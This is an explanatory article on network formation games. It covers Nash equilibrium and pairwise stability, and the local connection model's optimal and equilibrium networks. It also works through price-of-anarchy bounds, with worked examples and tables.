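# Network formation games with selfish agents: the local connection model, efficiency bounds and what equilibrium networks reveal

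## Games, equilibrium and the price of anarchy

A network formation game models how a network forms without a central planner. Each participant chooses which links to pay for based only on their own costs and benefits, and these choices together determine the network. Economists have used such games to study friendship, business contacts and how news of job openings spreads. Computer scientists took them up because of the internet, which independent service providers built piece by piece. According to the lecture slides *Network Formation Games*, the standard models all capture a conflict between spending little on building and getting a network that serves the player well. The theory studies which networks remain stable when every player is free to change their own links, and how much those networks cost compared with the best one a planner could build.

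### Networks and games

A network is a set of nodes with links between some pairs of them. The distance between two nodes is the number of links on a shortest path between them, or infinity if no path exists. The diameter is the largest distance between any two nodes. In the line A–B–C–D, the ends are three links apart, so the diameter is 3. If the only links instead join B to each of the other three nodes, the network is a star with B as its hub, and its diameter is 2. The line and the star are both trees, meaning that they are connected and contain no cycle, so removing any link splits them in two. The complete network links every pair of nodes directly.

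A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a cost (or payoff) for each that depends on everyone's choices. The EPFL lecture slides *Networks Out Of Control* use a textbook example, the prisoner's dilemma, as a warm-up. The police hold two friends for the same crime, and each can confess or deny it. If both deny it, each bears a cost of 2. If both confess, each bears 5. If only one confesses, that one bears 1 and the other bears 10. Confessing lowers each one's cost whatever the other does, so both confess.

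That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The two friends would both be better off if both denied, but neither can bring that about alone. Some games have no such equilibrium unless players randomize. For example, if one person wants to eat lunch where an enemy eats and the enemy wants to eat elsewhere, one of them always has a reason to move. Work on network formation mostly considers pure equilibria, in which nobody randomizes, so whether one exists has to be settled for each model. *Cooperation in Bilateral Generalized Network Creation* (Gawendowicz, Lenzner and Weyand, 2025) still lists their existence as an open problem for a version of the game in which links have different lengths.

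In most network formation games the players are the nodes, and a strategy is a list of the other players to link to. In the local connection model, each player pays an edge price α for every link they buy, plus the sum of their distances to the other players. Suppose there are four players and α = 3. B has bought links to A and C, and C has bought a link to D, which gives the line A–B–C–D. A link from A to D would shorten the distance between them from 3 to 1, and a link from A to C would also save A 2 in total distance. Each link has a price of 3, so A buys neither. B and C cannot drop a link without disconnecting themselves from another player, and they cannot lower their costs by rearranging their purchases. The line is therefore an equilibrium network.

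Whether the line is an equilibrium depends on who bought each link. If A had bought the link to B, the line would not be an equilibrium, because A could replace that link with one to C and reduce the sum of its distances from 6 to 5.

### Links that need consent

So far a player could create a link alone by paying for it. That suits a link from one web page to another, but a friendship or a cable between two companies needs both sides to agree, and Nash equilibrium is of little use for such links. Suppose two players would each get a benefit of 3 from a link that costs each of them 1. If neither proposes it, neither can gain by proposing it alone, because a one-sided proposal builds nothing. Staying apart is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though both players would be better off with the link. *The Price of Anarchy in Network Creation Games* (Demaine, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2012) points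 out that when every link needs two requests, making no requests is an equilibrium for any number of players, and its cost is infinite because no player can reach any other.

The usual remedy is pairwise stability, which Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, introduced. It reflects an asymmetry in most relationships: starting one takes two people and ending it takes one. A network is pairwise stable if it passes two tests:

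- no player would gain by cutting any one of their links;
- for any two players without a link, if one of them would strictly gain from having it, the other would strictly lose.

The two-player example fails the second test when the players stay apart. The line of four passes both tests at α = 3 if each end of a link now pays the full price. Cutting a link disconnects somebody, and a new link between A and D would save each player 2 but cost each 3. Definitions differ slightly over ties. Jackson and Wolinsky assume that a link forms when one player gains and the other is indifferent, while Gawendowicz and colleagues require both to gain.

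Pairwise stability considers one link at a time, whereas Nash equilibrium lets a player change all their links at once. This difference matters less than it seems for cutting links. Corbo and Parkes, who studied the game with distances and two-sided consent in 2005, showed that a player who would gain by cutting several links at once would also gain by cutting just one of them. Gawendowicz and colleagues proved by a new argument that the same holds when links differ in length. The more serious limitation is that pairwise stability doesn't rule out networks that larger groups could improve together. Three players might all benefit from a joint rearrangement that no pair would start. Jackson and Wolinsky call their notion relatively weak for reasons of this kind, but defend it because it often rules out most networks anyway. Later work has defined stricter versions, up to equilibria that no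 coalition of any size can improve on.

### Social cost and the two ratios

The standard measure for comparing a stable network with the best possible one is the social cost, the sum of all players' costs. It does not depend on how those costs are divided among the players. In a four-player star with α = 3, a hub that buys all three links has a cost of 12 and the others 5 each. If the others buy the links, the hub has a cost of 3 and the others 8 each. The social cost is 27 in both cases. When a game is stated in payoffs, the corresponding sum is welfare, and Jackson and Wolinsky call a network that maximizes it strongly efficient.

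The table shows four networks on four players at α = 3. The distance column counts every pair twice because the distance between two players is part of each player's cost.

| Network | Links | Sum of distances | Social cost | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 3 | 18 | 27 | Yes |
| Cycle | 4 | 16 | 28 | No: the buyer of any link gains by dropping it |
| Line | 3 | 20 | 29 | Yes, if the inner players bought the end links |
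| Complete | 6 | 12 | 30 | No: the buyer of any link gains by dropping it |

No four-agent network has a lower social cost than the star, and only the star and the line can be equilibria at this price. The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost, here 29/27, or about 1.07. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium, here 27/27 = 1. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, with a social cost of 10, and the lowest possible social cost is 4, so both ratios are 2.5.

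The price of anarchy is the relevant bound when players build without coordination, because nothing guarantees that they avoid the worst equilibrium. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004) named the price of stability in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, with a different situation in mind, in which a protocol designer proposes a network to all users and each can accept or defect. The designer would propose the best equilibrium, and any cost above the optimum would come from the requirement that the network be stable. Neither ratio predicts which equilibrium the players will reach. A price of anarchy of 5 means that no equilibrium costs more than five times the optimum, but typical outcomes may be far better.

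Exact values of the price of anarchy are rare once the number of players n is large, so most results are stated only up to a constant factor. A price of anarchy of O(√α) grows no faster than some fixed multiple of √α. Ω marks a lower bound in the same sense, and Θ means that both bounds hold. A "constant" price of anarchy, written O(1), stays below a fixed number however many players join.

### Why selfish builders miss the optimum

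A link that one player buys also shortens paths for others, who pay nothing for it. Economists call this an externality. Bala and Goyal (2000) observe in *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation* that its size depends on how much a benefit decays or is delayed as it travels through intermediate players.

One consequence is that players buy too few links, as an example with three players shows. When α = 1.5, the line A–B–C has a social cost of 2 × 1.5 + 8 = 11. A link between A and C would cost 1.5 and bring each of them one step closer to the other, for a total saving of 2, so building it would lower the social cost. Neither player builds it, because the buyer would pay 1.5 and save only 1. The complete triangle is not an equilibrium for the same reason, since the buyer of any link would drop it. Every equilibrium costs 11 and the triangle costs 10.5, so even the best equilibrium is worse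 than the optimum, and the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 22/21.

Players may also build the right number of links in the wrong places, because each buys the link that is best for themselves. The line and the star on four players both have three links, but the line's total cost is 2 higher. C pays for the link to D because C needs to reach D. The total cost would be lower if D were attached to B instead, but C cannot buy a link between two other players, and B would have to pay 3 to get one step closer to D.

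In the local connection model, players benefit from each other's links, so the more links others build, the fewer a player needs to buy. *Networks Out Of Control* classes this as a game of strategic substitutes. Externalities can also be harmful, and then players may build too many links. In Jackson and Wolinsky's co-author model, a researcher divides limited time among joint projects, so each new co-author takes time away from the existing ones. An even number of researchers would do best in separate pairs, but the pairwise stable networks consist of groups in which everybody works with everybody, because a researcher who adds a collaborator does not bear the loss to the existing ones.

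### Origins, and two kinds of connection game

Sociologists had studied social networks for decades before Jackson and Wolinsky asked in 1996 which networks would last if the nodes chose the links. They found that an efficient network may not be stable, and that guaranteeing the stability of some efficient network may require giving resources to players who contribute nothing to its value. The practice of measuring such inefficiency by the worst case came from computer science. In *Worst-case Equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) studied users who send traffic over parallel links, and proposed the "coordination ratio", which compares the worst Nash equilibrium with the social optimum. In their smallest example, two users with one unit of traffic each choose between two identical links by a coin flip. The busier link then carries 1.5 units on average, whereas a planner would put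 one unit on each. They proved that the ratio never exceeds 3/2 for two identical links. Bala and Goyal (2000) let a single player create a link and pay for it alone, which made link formation an ordinary noncooperative game. Its dynamics often settle on a wheel (one directed cycle through everyone) or a star. Fabrikant, Luthra, Maneva, Papadimitriou and Shenker (2003) then applied the worst-case ratio to a game in which nodes pay for links and for distance. Demaine and colleagues describe that game as an attempt to unite two older problems, the cost of building a network and the cost of using it.

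In the local connection game, or local connection model, of Fabrikant and colleagues, the players are nodes that want short paths to all the others and can buy only links attached to themselves. In the global connection game, which Anshelevich and colleagues studied, the players are outside the network. They are given a map of possible links, each with its own cost, and each of k players wants a path from a given starting point to a given destination, which may run anywhere on the map. Players whose paths use the same link split its cost equally, so a link that costs 12 and carries four players costs each of them 3. Players therefore benefit from sharing links, and the length of a path matters to them only if it changes what they pay. This model fits roads or pipelines better than friendships.

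A pure Nash equilibrium always exists in the global game. The price of anarchy is at most k, and a network with two links can reach that bound. Suppose all k players want to get from the same start to the same destination, and can use either a link that costs 1 or a link that costs k. If they all share the expensive link, each pays 1. A player who switched alone to the cheap link would also pay 1, so no one gains by switching. Together they pay k, although sharing the cheap link would cost them only 1 in total. The price of stability is at most H_k, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, which grows roughly as the logarithm of k. For 100 players, the two bounds are 100 and about 5.2.

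## The local connection model and its best and stable networks

The local connection model began as a question about the internet, which in 2003 consisted of more than 12,000 autonomous systems, separately managed networks that each pick their own providers and peers. UC Berkeley's *On a Network Creation Game*, the slides of Fabrikant's talk on the model, uses AT&T as an example of a company that wants short paths to all the other networks but has no interest in how well the internet works as a whole. Fabrikant and colleagues wanted to know how much worse a network gets when its users build it for their own benefit, without central control.

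### What a player pays

Each of n players chooses a set of other players and buys a link to each of them. The set may be empty, or it may contain everybody. Two players have a link between them if at least one of them bought it, and every player can use it regardless of who paid. The cost of player u is

cost(u) = α × (number of links u buys) + (sum of u's distances to all other players).

A player who cannot reach every other player has an infinite cost. Computer scientists also call the local connection model the sum game, to distinguish it from the max game, in which only the distance to the farthest player counts.

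In an example from Fabrikant's talk, a player has bought one link and their distances to the other players sum to 13, so their cost is α + 13. A second link would bring one player 1 step closer and another 3 steps closer, changing the cost to 2α + 9. The player buys the link if α is below 4.

Whether a given α is high or low depends on n, because each player's cost includes the sum of distances to all other players. Demaine and colleagues point out that dividing every cost by n turns this sum into an average distance and the edge price into α/n, without changing any player's choices. With 1,000 players, a link at an edge price of 1,000 is worth buying if it shortens the buyer's average distance by more than 1. At an edge price of 2, it only has to shorten that distance by more than 0.002. The thresholds at α = 1 and α = 2 that appear below are therefore very low edge prices when n is large.

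The model's inventors acknowledged its simplifications. It gives every destination the same weight, although most real participants do not want to be close to everyone. The UC Berkeley slides suggest weighting distances by traffic instead. The infinite cost of disconnection is also extreme, because a player u who has bought the only link to some other player will keep paying for it at any price. Fabrikant called this "perfect blackmail" and proposed a large but finite penalty, which other researchers later studied.

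Every equilibrium network is connected, because a player with an infinite cost could make it finite by buying links to everyone. In equilibrium, no two players both pay for the same link, because either could stop paying and save α without losing the link. *Network Creation Games* (Serna, 2026) gives a six-player example that is not an equilibrium, because players 3 and 5 both pay for the link between them. Player 3 is linked to every other player, and player 1 is also linked to players 2 and 4. Player 1 has bought two links and has distances of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 to the others, for a cost of 2α + 7. The distances sum to 46 over all six players (the slides print 56, an addition error).

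In an equilibrium or an optimal network, two players never both pay for the same link. The social cost is therefore α|E| plus the sum of all distances, where |E| is the number of links and the distance between each pair of players is counted twice, once for each player.

### The best network

The optimum follows from counting pairs. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs of players. A pair with a link is at distance 1 and adds 2 to the sum of distances, once for each player. A pair without a link is at distance 2 or more and adds at least 4. The sum of distances is therefore at least

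2|E| + 4(n(n−1)/2 − |E|) = 2n(n−1) − 2|E|,

and adding the price of the links gives

social cost ≥ 2n(n−1) + (α − 2)|E|.

The two sides are equal exactly when no pair is more than two steps apart (diameter at most 2). Adding a link to such a network costs α and shortens only the distance between its two ends, from 2 to 1, which saves 2 in total.

When α is below 2, each additional link lowers the bound, so the complete network is the only optimum, with a social cost of n(n−1)(1 + α/2). When α is above 2, the bound is lowest with the fewest links that keep the network connected, which is n−1. Such a network is a tree, and it reaches the bound only if its diameter is 2, which is true only of stars. In any other tree, some link joins two players who each have another neighbour, and those two neighbours are three steps apart. The star's social cost is (n−1)(2n + α − 2). Serna notes that at α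 = 2 the bound does not depend on the number of links, so every network with a diameter of at most 2 is optimal.

The table gives the two costs for 100 players. Its last column shows which of the two networks are equilibria, and the next part explains why.

| Edge price α | Complete network | Star | Which of the two are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12,375 | 19,651.5 | Complete network |
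| 1 | 14,850 | 19,701 | Both |
| 1.5 | 17,325 | 19,750.5 | Star |
| 2 | 19,800 | 19,800 | Star |
| 10 | 59,400 | 20,592 | Star |

The star's advantage at higher link prices depends on measuring the quality of connections only by the number of steps. In a star of 100 players, traffic between all 4,851 pairs of outer players passes through the hub, and the model adds no cost for this. In a talk, Fabrikant lists congestion as a problem for stars and asks what would happen if players paid for links that clog easily. Fabrikant also suggests that the internet often resembles a complete network, a star or a tree at a given scale, though it is not strictly any of them.

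### Which of them players would leave alone

As in the earlier example with three players, a new link saves at least 2 in total, but its buyer may save only 1. The complete network therefore stops being an equilibrium once α exceeds 1, although it remains the optimum up to α = 2.

When α ≤ 1, a complete network in which no two players pay for the same link is an equilibrium. Suppose u drops k of the links that u bought. If u still has at least one link, each of those k players is now two steps away instead of one, so u saves αk in link costs but adds k to its total distance, which is no gain. If u has no links left, it is cut off, which is worse still. When α < 1, the complete network is the only equilibrium network, because buying any missing link would reduce the buyer's total distance by at least 1 and cost less than 1.

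The star is an equilibrium for every α ≥ 1, whoever bought its links. The hub already has a link to everyone, and dropping one would disconnect a player. An outer player could change purchases in two ways:

- Adding k links to other outer players costs αk and saves k, which is no gain when α ≥ 1.
- An outer player who bought the link to the hub could replace it with links to k other outer players. Those k players would then be one step away, the hub two steps and everyone else three. The player's cost would change by α(k−1) + n − 1 − 2k, which for α ≥ 1 is at least n − 2 − k. This is never negative, because there are only n − 2 other outer players.

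The model therefore has a pure equilibrium at every edge price, which is more than one can say of some of its variants.

At exactly α = 1 there are many more equilibria. *On Strong Equilibria and Improvement Dynamics in Network Creation Games* (Janus and de Keijzer, 2017) proved that they are exactly the networks with a diameter of at most 2. In such a network, each other player v adds 2 to player u's cost if u pays for a link to v (1 for the link and 1 for the distance), and also 2 if there is no link (all for the distance), so u has nothing to gain from changing purchases. Only a link that v paid for is cheaper for u, and u has no control over that. For 100 players, the social cost of an equilibrium therefore ranges from 14,850 (the optimum) to 19,701.

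### The price of stability

For α ≤ 1 the complete network is both optimal and an equilibrium, and for α ≥ 2 the star is, so the price of stability is 1 in both ranges.

Between 1 and 2 the optimum is the complete network, and players would dismantle it. The star is still an equilibrium, so the best equilibrium costs no more than the star does. Dividing the star's cost by that of the complete network gives an upper bound:

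price of stability ≤ (2n + α − 2) / (n(1 + α/2)) = 4/(2 + α) − (4 − 2α)/(n(2 + α)).

For three players and α = 1.5, the bound is 22/21, the value found earlier for the line A–B–C. The bound is always below 4/(2 + α), and hence below 4/3. It comes close to 4/3 only when α is just above 1 and n is large. *Local Connection Game*, from the University of Rome Tor Vergata, derives the same limit by letting α fall to 1, where the ratio is (4n − 2)/(3n).

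The same ratio is the price of anarchy in this interval. If two players were three or more steps apart, either could save at least 2 by buying a link for less than 2, so every equilibrium network has a diameter of at most 2. Its social cost is 2n(n−1) + (α − 2)|E|, which is highest when there are as few links as possible, so the star is the worst equilibrium. Equilibria with more links have a lower social cost, so the price of stability can be lower than the bound.

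For a fixed α between 1 and 2 and a large number of players, however, the improvement over the star is negligible. A player who buys k links, receives f links from others and is within two steps of everybody pays

2(n − 1) − f + (α − 1)k.

Each purchase adds α − 1 to this cost, so players buy only as many links as they need to keep everybody within two steps. In a dense network they need few. *Anarchy Is Free in Network Creation* (Graham, Hamilton and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea in a proof about higher edge prices. If every player has more than √(n log n) links, then a player who drops all purchases and buys links to √(n log n) others at random has a positive chance of being within two steps of everybody, so some set of that many links must achieve this.

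In the remaining case, some player v has at most √(n log n) links. Any player without a link to v can get within two steps of everyone by buying links to v and all of v's neighbours. The neighbours may need to buy more, up to n − 1 links each, but there are at most √(n log n) of them. In both cases the total number of links grows more slowly than n², whereas the complete network has about n²/2. Every equilibrium then costs roughly 2n², as the star does, and the price of stability approaches 4/(2 + α). At α = 1.5 this is 8/7, so even the best equilibrium costs about 14% more than the optimum.

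Players who could make agreements would not accept the star when α is between 1 and 2. Suppose three outer players A, B and C agree that A buys a link to B, B to C, and C to A. Each pays α and gets one step closer to two players, for a gain of 2 − α. Janus and de Keijzer study strong equilibria, networks in which no group of players can change their links in a way that benefits every member. In this range of α, a strong equilibrium exists only for three players (a star) or four (a cycle in which each player buys one link). With five or more players, some group can always gain by deviating, whatever the network. When α is at least 2, every star is a strong equilibrium. Andelman and colleagues conjectured this in 2009, and Janus and de Keijzer proved it.

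### A cycle of five players

Stars and complete networks are the easiest equilibria to verify, but other equilibria can cost more than the optimum, even when the optimum is also an equilibrium. One example is a cycle of five players in which A buys a link to B, B to C, C to D, D to E, and E to A. Each player is one step from two others and two steps from the remaining two, so each has a cost of α + 6.

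All five positions are alike, so checking A is enough. Without A's own purchase, the network is the line B–C–D–E–A, whose links the other players bought. A can buy links to any combination of B, C and D, but has no reason to buy one to E, because E has already bought that link. Finding a player's best set of links is computationally hard in general, but here there are only eight sets to compare.

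| A buys links to | A's distances to B, C, D, E | A's cost | Better than the cycle for A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | If α > 4 |
| B (the cycle) | 1, 2, 2, 1 | α + 6 | – |
| C | 2, 1, 2, 1 | α + 6 | Never, always equal |
| D | 3, 2, 1, 1 | α + 7 | Never |
| Any two of B, C and D | one distance of 2, the rest 1 | 2α + 5 | If α < 1 |
| B, C and D | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3α + 4 | If α < 1 |

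The cycle is therefore an equilibrium exactly when 1 ≤ α ≤ 4. If A drops a link, A saves α but is left at the end of a line, where the distances sum to 10 instead of 6, so A gains only if α > 4. In the cycle of four players, dropping a link adds only 2 to the buyer's distances, so that cycle was not an equilibrium at α = 3.

The social cost of the five-player cycle is 5α + 30, which is less than the cost of the star when α is below 2. At α = 1.5 the cycle costs 37.5, the star 38 and the complete network 35. Here the best equilibrium is better than the star. Above α = 2 the star costs less than the cycle. At α = 4 the cycle costs 50 and the star 48, so the cycle has a fifth link that a planner would leave out. No player gains by removing a link, because its buyer's total distance would rise by 4, which equals the link's cost.

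The cycle is a fragile equilibrium, because A loses nothing by linking to C instead of B. If A switches at α = 4, E's distances sum to 7, and E can reduce the sum to 6 by replacing the link to A with a link to C. Now C is linked to everyone, so D can drop the link to E, which saves 4 and adds only 1 to D's total distance. The result is a star with C as its hub. Over the three moves, the social cost goes from 50 to 52, back to 50, and then to 48.

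Fabrikant and colleagues called an equilibrium transient if players can leave it through a series of moves like these, none of which raises the mover's cost. Their simulations started from a random network, and players took turns choosing their best links until nobody wanted to change. For α above 2, the result was most often a star.

Five players at α = 4 can also do worse than the ratio of 50 to 48. The line A–B–C–D–E is an equilibrium if C buys the links to B and D, B buys the link to A, and D buys the link to E. An end player such as A could reduce the sum of its distances from 10 to 6 by buying a link to D, but the saving of 4 would only equal the link's price. The line costs 56, so the price of anarchy for five players at α = 4 is at least 56/48, or 7/6.

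## How distance limits bound the cost of selfishness

The line of five players costs 7/6 of the optimum at α = 4, so the price of anarchy can be at least that high. An upper bound has to hold for every equilibrium network of every size. Nobody can list them all, so the proofs compare each player's current cost with the cost of one or two simple alternatives, such as buying a single link to a distant player. In equilibrium no alternative is cheaper, which limits both how far apart the players can be and how many links they pay for.

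### How far apart two players can be

Suppose u and v are 2k steps apart and u considers buying a link to v. With the link, v would be 1 step away instead of 2k, which saves u 2k − 1. The player just before v on the shortest path would be 2 steps away instead of 2k − 1, which saves 2k − 3. The savings keep shrinking by 2 until they reach the player who was k + 1 steps away and would now be k. In total, u saves at least

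1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2k − 1) = k².

The link costs α, so k² ≤ α in an equilibrium. The diameter of an equilibrium network is therefore at most 2√α + 1, according to lecture slides from the University of Rome Tor Vergata.

At α = 100, two players cannot stay 22 steps apart, because a link between them would save its buyer at least 121. They cannot stay 21 steps apart either, because the link would save at least 20 + 18 + … + 2 = 110. At 20 steps, the saving along the path is exactly 100, which only covers the price of the link. The diameter is therefore at most 20, however many players the network has. The line of five players at α = 4 is also exactly at its limit, since its ends are four steps apart.

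### From the diameter to the social cost

A network with a small diameter can still have a high social cost if it has too many links. With 100 players and α = 100, the complete network has a diameter of 1, but its social cost is 17 times that of the star. Bounding the social cost therefore also requires a limit on the number of links.

The optimal network costs at least α(n−1) + n(n−1), because any connected network needs n−1 links and every distance is at least 1. In an equilibrium network of diameter d, the distances sum to at most d × n(n−1), which is at most d times the optimal cost. To bound the cost of the links, the University of Rome slides divide them into two groups.

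A bridge is a link whose removal would disconnect the network. No player will drop a bridge, whatever it costs. But a network has at most n−1 bridges, so together they cost at most α(n−1), and the links in even the best network cost at least that much.

Each remaining link is optional, meaning its buyer could drop it and still reach everybody. Suppose u pays for such a link to v. In a tree of shortest paths from u to all other players, let the branch of v be the part that u reaches through v. The link from u to v is not a bridge, so some other link also connects this branch to the rest of the network. If u drops the link to v, u can still reach v by going to the near end of that other link (at most d steps), crossing it, and following the branch up to v (at most d steps). The path then continues from v as before, so u's path to any player in the branch grows by at most 2d steps.

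Dropping the link would save u the price α and increase its distance to each player in the branch by at most 2d. In equilibrium, the branch must therefore contain at least α/(2d) players. The branches reached through different links don't overlap and together contain at most n−1 players, so u pays for at most 2d(n−1)/α optional links. These links cost u at most 2d(n−1) in total. This bound doesn't depend on α because players buy fewer optional links when links are expensive.

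Adding up the three parts for all n players gives

social cost ≤ d × n(n−1) + α(n−1) + 2d × n(n−1) ≤ 3d × optimum.

With d at most 2√α + 1, the price of anarchy is at most 6√α + 3, which is O(√α). Fabrikant and colleagues proved a bound of this order when they introduced the model. The bound does not depend on the number of players, n, but it weakens as α grows. When α is near n², for example, it grows in proportion to n.

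### Measuring from a single player

Albers, Eilts and colleagues (2014), in *On Nash equilibria for a network creation game*, improved on this bound in work that they first presented in 2006. One of their tools compares everybody's cost with the distances of a single player r. Draw the tree of shortest paths from r. Every other player could keep only those tree links that they already pay for, drop their other purchases, and buy one link to r. The tree would remain intact, so they could reach anyone by going to r first, which takes at most one step more than r needs. Since no player gains by doing this, summing over all players gives

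social cost ≤ 2α(n−1) + n × (sum of r's distances) + (n−1)².

The first term is the cost of the n−1 links of the tree and up to n−1 new links to r. Demaine and colleagues divide this limit by the optimum and find that the price of anarchy is at most d + 1 if nobody is more than d steps from r. At α = 100 this lowers the bound from 60 to 21. The bound also holds when d is the largest distance from the best-placed player instead of the diameter. In the line of five players, nobody is more than two steps from the middle, so the bound is 3, compared with a true ratio of 7/6.

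Albers and colleagues proved that for every α the price of anarchy is at most

15 × (1 + (min{α²/n, n²/α})^(1/3)).

When α is at most √n, the first fraction is at most 1 and the bound is at most 30. Lin had independently proved a constant bound for α = O(√n) in a class project in 2003. As α increases above √n, the bound rises to a peak of 15(1 + n^(1/3)) at α = n, where the two fractions are equal, and then falls. For a million players, the peak is 1,515. The bound was the first to show that the ratio grows more slowly than n at every edge price.

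### More players, shorter distances

The k² calculation counts only the players on the path between u and v. In a large network, many other players are likely to be near v, and a link to v would also bring u closer to them. Demaine and colleagues turned this observation into a method by asking how many players must be within a given number of steps of each player.

The proof begins with a lower bound on how many players are within two steps of any player u. Suppose at least half of the others are farther away (if not, about half the network is already close). The shortest path from u to each of these distant players passes through someone exactly two steps from u. If the paths to more than α players, counting w itself, went through the same player w, u would buy a link to w and get one step closer to all of them. Each such w is therefore on the paths to at most α players, so more than n/(2α)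 players must be exactly two steps from u. With a million players and α = 100, every player has more than 5,000 others within two steps.

Suppose some player v is six or more steps from u. The players within two steps of u are at least four steps from v, and a link from v to u would bring them all within three. There are more than n/(2α) of them, so v gains by buying the link if n/(2α) is at least α. So when n is above 2α², no two players are more than five steps apart, and the price of anarchy is at most 6. At α = 100, this requires more than 20,000 players.

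With more than 2α³ players, the bound falls to 4. Every player then has more than α² players within two steps, so at least one player and their neighbours together number more than α. Anyone four or more steps from that player would gain by linking to them, so everybody is within three steps of them. At α = 100, a network of more than two million players therefore costs at most four times the optimum. Long distances are harder to sustain in a large network because a link that shortens them brings its buyer closer to more players.

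### When the ratio tends to 1

For fixed α, the bound can usually be lowered from 4 to almost 1 as the number of players grows. Graham and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy tends to 1 for every constant non-integer α above 2, so with many players even the worst equilibrium costs hardly more than the star.

When n is large, a network costs about as much as the star if almost all pairs of players are at most two steps apart and the number of links grows more slowly than n². The proof shows that every equilibrium has these properties. If every player has more than √(n log n) links, the previous section's argument about random purchases applies, so any player can get within two steps of everyone else at negligible cost.

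Otherwise, some player v has few neighbours. Most of the proof concerns the players two steps from v, who might have bought many links to each other. Let w be one of them. It could replace all the links it bought to the others with links to all of v's neighbours. Every player two steps from v is linked to one of those neighbours, so w would still be within two steps of them all.

Dropping a link to x saves w α but puts x one step farther away, along with at most ⌊α⌋ − 1 players whom v reaches through x, where ⌊α⌋ is α rounded down. (If v reached more players through x, v would have bought a link to x.) So w loses at most ⌊α⌋ for each dropped link. At α = 2.5, w gains at least 0.5 for each dropped link and pays 2.5 for each link to a neighbour of v. In equilibrium, w can therefore have bought at most five of the dropped links for each neighbour v has. Since v has few neighbours, the network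 has few links. Graham and colleagues then use the scarcity of links to show that very few players are three or four steps from v, and once n exceeds α³, nobody is farther away than that.

When α is a whole number, the saving and the loss can be equal, so w may have no reason to drop anything. Expensive equilibria then exist. In one example with α = 2 and 100 players, 50 players are all linked to one another. Each of them also buys a link to a different one of the other 50, who has no other links. The network costs 22,250, compared with 19,800 for the star, a ratio of about 1.12.

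It is stable because its players exactly break even on the obvious changes:

- An inner player who drops a link to another inner player saves 2, but is now one step farther from that player and from the outer player attached to them.
- An outer player who buys a link to a second inner player pays 2 and gets one step closer to two players.

Graham and colleagues show that no combination of changes produces a net gain. The same construction works for every whole number α ≥ 2 if each inner player has α − 1 outer players attached. As the network grows, its cost approaches 3/2 − 3/(4α) times the optimum. This factor is 1.125 at α = 2 and close to 1.5 when α is large.

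These equilibria depend on exact ties between a link's price and the steps it saves. At α = 2.01 the inner players in the example would drop links, and at α = 1.99 the outer players would buy them. Real link prices are unlikely to equal a whole number of steps exactly, so the exception is mainly of mathematical interest.

The speed of convergence is a more serious limitation. For n above α³, Graham and colleagues bound the ratio by

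1 + 200α⁶/(α − ⌊α⌋)² × √(log n / n).

At α = 2.5, this bound improves on the earlier bound of 4 only above roughly 100 billion players, and it comes within 1% of the optimum only at about 14 quadrillion. The bound is weaker still when α is just above a whole number, because α − ⌊α⌋ is close to zero. According to the paper, one of the constants in the proof may be too generous, so the true ratio may approach 1 with far fewer players.

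### Growth in rounds

A fixed α becomes a very low price as the network grows. Demaine and colleagues consider α ≈ n perhaps the most interesting case, because a link then costs about as much as one step of average distance. Counting the players within two steps doesn't help there, since n/(2α) is only about 1/2. Demaine and colleagues therefore repeat the count at larger and larger distances.

Suppose every player has more than Y players within k steps, counting themselves. Then either some player has more than half of the network within 4k + 1 steps, or every player has more than Y × kn/α players within 5k + 1 steps. To see why, take any player u who has at most half of the network within 4k + 1 steps.

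1. Among the players exactly 4k + 1 steps from u, choose a set of centres that are all more than 2k steps from each other, and keep adding centres until no more fit. Everybody at this distance is then within 2k steps of some centre.
2. The shortest path from u to anyone farther out passes close to one of the centres. Assign each of these distant players to that centre.
3. A link from u to a centre would bring u at least 2k steps closer to every player assigned to it. Since u has not bought the link, each centre has at most α/(2k) players assigned to it. At least half of the network is farther out, so there are at least kn/α centres.
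4. Each centre has more than Y players within k steps. These groups do not overlap, because the centres are more than 2k steps apart, and all of them are within 5k + 1 steps of u.

One round of this argument explains the cube root in the formula of Albers and colleagues for α up to n. In a connected network, every player has more than k players within k steps (unless that already covers the whole network), and so more than k²n/α within about 5k steps. Someone about 11k steps from that player could buy one link to them and get at least k steps closer to everyone in this larger group, saving k³n/α. In equilibrium this saving is at most the link's price, α, so k is at most (α²/n)^(1/3).

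Further rounds give larger increases because the multiplier kn/α grows with k. The table starts from five steps and shows the case α = n, where the multiplier is k. It assumes that no player has yet reached half of the network.

| Steps | Every player has more than this many players within that distance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 26 | 25 |
| 131 | 650 |
| 656 | 85,150 |
| 3,281 | 55,858,400 |

The distance grows about fivefold in each round, while the number of players is multiplied by 5, then 26, then 131, then 656. The last row is impossible in a network of a million players, so by then some player u must have more than half of the network nearby, within r steps. The rest cannot be much farther away, because anyone more than 2r + 2α/n steps from u could buy a link to u and get at least 2α/n steps closer to each player within r steps of u, which would save more than the link's price, α.

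After j rounds the distance is about 5^j, and the number of players is at least 5^(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (j−1)), or roughly 5^(j²/2). There are only n players, so j is at most about √(2 log₅ n). The largest distance from u and the price of anarchy are therefore both 2^O(√log n), meaning 2 raised to at most a fixed multiple of √log n. This bound grows more slowly than any positive power of n but faster than any power of log n.

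When α is greater than n, the multiplier kn/α exceeds 1 only when k is greater than α/n. Demaine and colleagues therefore start from k = 12 log₂ n, which covers every α up to 12n log₂ n. For larger α, Albers and colleagues had already proved a constant bound, so the 2^O(√log n) bound holds for every α.

The improvement takes effect only in very large networks. The next table compares upper bounds on the price of anarchy at α = n. The last column again starts from five steps. A different start would change its figures, but the growth argument would still give a looser bound at a million players and a tighter one at the two larger sizes.

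| Players | From the diameter limit | Albers and colleagues | Growth in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 2,001 | 1,515 | 5,253 |
| 10¹² | 2,000,001 | 150,015 | 131,253 |
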